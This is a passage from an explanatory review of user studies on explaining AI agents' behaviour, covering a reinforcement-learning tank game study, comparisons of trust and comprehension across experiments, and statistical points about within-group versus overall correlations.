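Whether comprehension rises can depend on how researchers test it. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested 124 students' understanding of the same agent in two ways. The agent controlled a tank in a simple war game and chose a target 14 times. The students predicted each choice before the agent made it, and at the end they described in writing how the agent worked.

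The students had no training in AI. After each choice, one group saw heat maps of the objects that had most affected the agent's estimates. Another saw bars that divided the agent's expected future score into types, such as points for destroying enemy forts or penalties for damage to friendly ones. A third group saw both, and the rest saw only the agent's actions.

Students who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. The researchers scored the descriptions mainly on four ideas, including that the agent tries to maximise its score and that it attacks enemies rather than friends. The bars made the idea about maximising the score easy to notice, and 36 of the 46 students who mentioned it had seen the bars.

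The students' predictions were less favourable to the explanations. At three of the 14 choices, students with both explanations predicted least accurately and those with none most accurately. At one of these choices, a student without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A student with both explanations tried to combine the tank's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the health of each target, and predicted wrongly.

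The bars did seem to help in other situations. When the game included an enemy tank, most students expected the agent to attack it to protect a friendly city. The agent usually ignored enemy tanks, and students who had seen the bars were more likely to predict this.

The agent also wrongly expected penalties for damaging its own side when it was attacking an enemy, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Only eight students showed any sign of noticing this fault, and all eight had seen the bars. The bars made the fault possible to find, but most students who saw them still missed it.

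Anderson and colleagues did not ask about trust or perceived understanding, so their results can't show whether such ratings would have matched performance on either test. Their only rating scale measured workload, and students who saw the bars found the task significantly more mentally demanding than students who saw only the heat maps. A researcher who treated low effort as a sign of understanding would have preferred the heat maps, even though the bars more clearly improved the students' descriptions.

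### Average gains and individual people

The results so far compare averages, either between groups or between the explanations that each person saw:

| Agent | People | Trust | Perceived understanding | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II player, causal explanations | 120 | No significant difference | No significant difference | Higher |
| Highway car, diagram against text | 231 | No significant difference | Not asked | Higher |
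| Quiz assistant, counterfactuals | 286 | No significant difference | Higher | No significant difference (quiz accuracy) |
| Taxi, visual against text | 10 | Higher | Higher | All completed answers correct |
| Robot teams, summaries | 20 | No significant difference | No significant difference | Higher |
| Robot teams, answers to questions | 21 | Higher | Higher | Higher |

Even the last row doesn't show that the people who trusted the robots most understood them best, because average trust and average comprehension can both rise when the more trusting people in each group understand less.

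The arithmetic is easiest to see with covariance, which is a correlation before dividing by how much each measure varies. For everyone in an experiment,

overall covariance = average covariance within the groups + covariance of the group averages

Suppose half the participants receive an explanation, and it raises average trust from 4.5 to 5.5 and the average test score from 45% to 65%. Within each group, trust has a standard deviation of 1 point, test scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the two have a correlation of −.2. The covariance within each group is therefore −.2 × 1 × 15 = −3. The group averages lie 0.5 points and 10 percentage points on either side of the overall averages, so the covariance between the group averages is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

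The total is +2, which corresponds to a correlation of about +.1 across all participants. Both averages have also risen, but a commander who picked the most trusting people from either group would tend to get those who knew less about the robot.

A correlation within each group would avoid this problem, but none of the experiments in the table reports a correlation between trust and comprehension in any form. The closest figures come from Silva and colleagues, who correlated ratings with quiz accuracy across their 286 participants:

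| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Trust and explainability ratings | .56 |
| Trust and accuracy | .15 |
| Explainability ratings and accuracy | .15 |

All three correlations are statistically significant, but they differ greatly in strength. If the measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation of .56 means someone with above-average trust has about a 69% chance of giving above-average explainability ratings. With a correlation of .15, the chance of above-average accuracy is about 55%, only slightly higher than the 50% expected by chance.

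These figures pool all eight groups, but differences between the groups account for only about 3% of the variation in trust, so they can't have contributed much to any correlation that involves trust. In this respect, the .56 correlation is better evidence than the .71 from the 2016 reconnaissance study. It suggests that people who feel they understand an assistant's explanations tend to trust the assistant more, although both trust and understanding are again self-reported.

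The relation between trust and accuracy could be somewhat stronger than .15, because unreliable measures weaken a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

The quiz had only 14 questions. If the quiz had a reliability of .5 and the trust scale had a reliability of .8, a true correlation of .24 would appear as .15.

However, understanding may not explain all of the relation. Participants saw the right answer and their running score after every question, and rated their trust only at the end. Those who had done well may have given the assistant some of the credit, as participants in the reconnaissance missions apparently did with their robot.

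Small samples are one reason to be cautious about correlations within groups. With 30 people, as in each StarCraft group, a correlation has to reach about .36 to be significant at the 5% level. With the ten people who questioned the taxi, it would have to reach .63. The StarCraft researchers could subtract each group's average from its members' trust ratings and prediction scores, then combine the groups. With all 120 people, a correlation of about .18 would be significant.

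A correlation within groups compares different people, so it also depends on how each person uses the rating scale. One person may give every robot a 6 or 7 while another never goes above 4, even if both understand the robots equally well. Designing a robot that adapts to a single teammate requires knowing whether that person's understanding rises when their trust does. To find out, researchers have to measure the same person several times and compare the changes in trust and understanding.

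Some of the experiments already have the data needed to test whether trust and comprehension rise together. The participants who questioned the robot teams each used two kinds of explanation, so the researchers could check whether those whose trust rose most also improved most on the comprehension questions. The military students each worked with eight robots, so the researchers could calculate a separate correlation between trust and comprehension for each student.
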